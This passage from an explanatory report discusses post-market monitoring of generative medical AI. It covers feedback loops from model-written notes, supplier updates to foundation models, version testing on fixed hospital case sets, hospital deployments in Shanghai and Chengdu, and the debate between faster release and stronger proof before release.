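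The model also changes the data it later receives. If doctors order a D-dimer test whenever the software raises an alarm, the order no longer reflects the doctors' own suspicion, and a model that relied on it will be less accurate. For vision-language models, text is a greater risk than test orders. If staff can copy a model's suggestions into the notes, as in the Kenyan trial, the hospital may later give the model its own guess as if it were a doctor's finding. The record should mark model-written text, and the software should leave that text out of the next prompt or label it clearly.

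### When the supplier changes the model

A product can change while its name and approval stay the same. Under a change control plan, the supplier may release a retrained version without a new FDA application. Many generative products will also depend on a foundation model, a general model such as GPT or Gemini that another company runs and updates.

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. It also proposes letting the foundation model's developer describe the model to the agency in confidential files. Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

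A hospital can check every new version of a model by running it on a fixed set of the hospital's own cases with confirmed diagnoses before staff see any output. Comparing total scores is not enough, because both versions may find 90 of 100 ill patients even though the new one misses six whom the old one found and finds six whom the old one missed. Clinicians should read the six newly missed cases, because an update that finds more mild pneumonias but misses early heart attacks is worse even if the total score is unchanged.

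Vision-language models can give different answers to the same case, so before testing an update the hospital should run the old version twice on the same cases. If 3% of answers change between those runs and 12% change with the new version, most of the difference comes from the update. The contract should guarantee a visible version number, advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version until the test is complete. If the supplier can't keep the foundation model unchanged, the hospital should repeat the test about once a week.

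### What hospitals have reported

Deployment of medical AI is well ahead of published monitoring. Doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai developed Med-Go, a language model that retrieves patients' histories during consultations and offers suggestions on complicated cases. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that 46 community health centres in the city's Pudong district and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere use it. Med-Go's accuracy at East Hospital is weak evidence of its accuracy in community centres, which see different patients.

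West China Hospital in Chengdu has built a system from more than 10 general models and over 50 specialised ones. According to the hospital, its documentation software generated more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved over 300,000 hours of paperwork, or about 16 minutes per record. These figures do not include errors, missed diagnoses or the number of records that doctors corrected. Monitoring the system could also become a lot of work. If each of 60 models changed twice a year, the hospital would have 120 updates to test each year.

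The clearest findings from hospitals, described in earlier sections, are the low use of AI-TEC at the Tsinghua eye clinic and the sepsis cases that Epic's alert missed in Michigan. In the MHRA's press release, Haris Shuaib said that performance can change once systems are in routine use. Shuaib runs Newton's Tree, a company that sells AI monitoring in Britain's National Health Service, and gave no figures, but the statement agrees with the other evidence.

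### Faster access or more proof first

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. It is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, where companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation. The UK's staged authorisations follow the same idea. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the FDA's paper, with widely differing advice.

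The argument for faster release is that delay also harms patients. In a clinic without a radiologist, the alternative to a model is no reading at all, and a model may be replaced before a long trial of it ends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would gain from quicker release, but its concern about delay is still valid.

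The case for requiring more proof before release is that monitoring often fails to deliver what its supporters promise. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that in a British call for evidence with 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the present rules are sufficient, though people who answer such calls are not a random sample. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a British charity, said that the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at scale.

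Calculating how long monitoring would take to detect a fall in accuracy can settle part of this dispute. Monitored release is reasonable for diabetic eye disease because the disease is common, a specialist can regrade a sample of the stored images within days, and most patients whose early disease is missed will be screened again. For ruling out aortic dissection, a single hospital would need more than eight years to notice that sensitivity had fallen to 80%, and a missed patient may die the same day. Such a model needs much stronger evidence from stored records and reader studies before any doctor relies on its negative results.

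Pooling data between hospitals would shorten the wait. Twenty departments of the same size could collect 86 dissections in about five months, which is a good argument for having suppliers or a national body do the monitoring. But pooled figures can hide a single hospital where a faulty data feed has ruined the model's performance, so each site would still have to monitor its own inputs. Monitored release also needs an end date. A provisional authorisation that expires unless the supplier produces the promised results gives the supplier a reason to collect them, and prevents hospitals from being left with a provisionally authorised model indefinitely.
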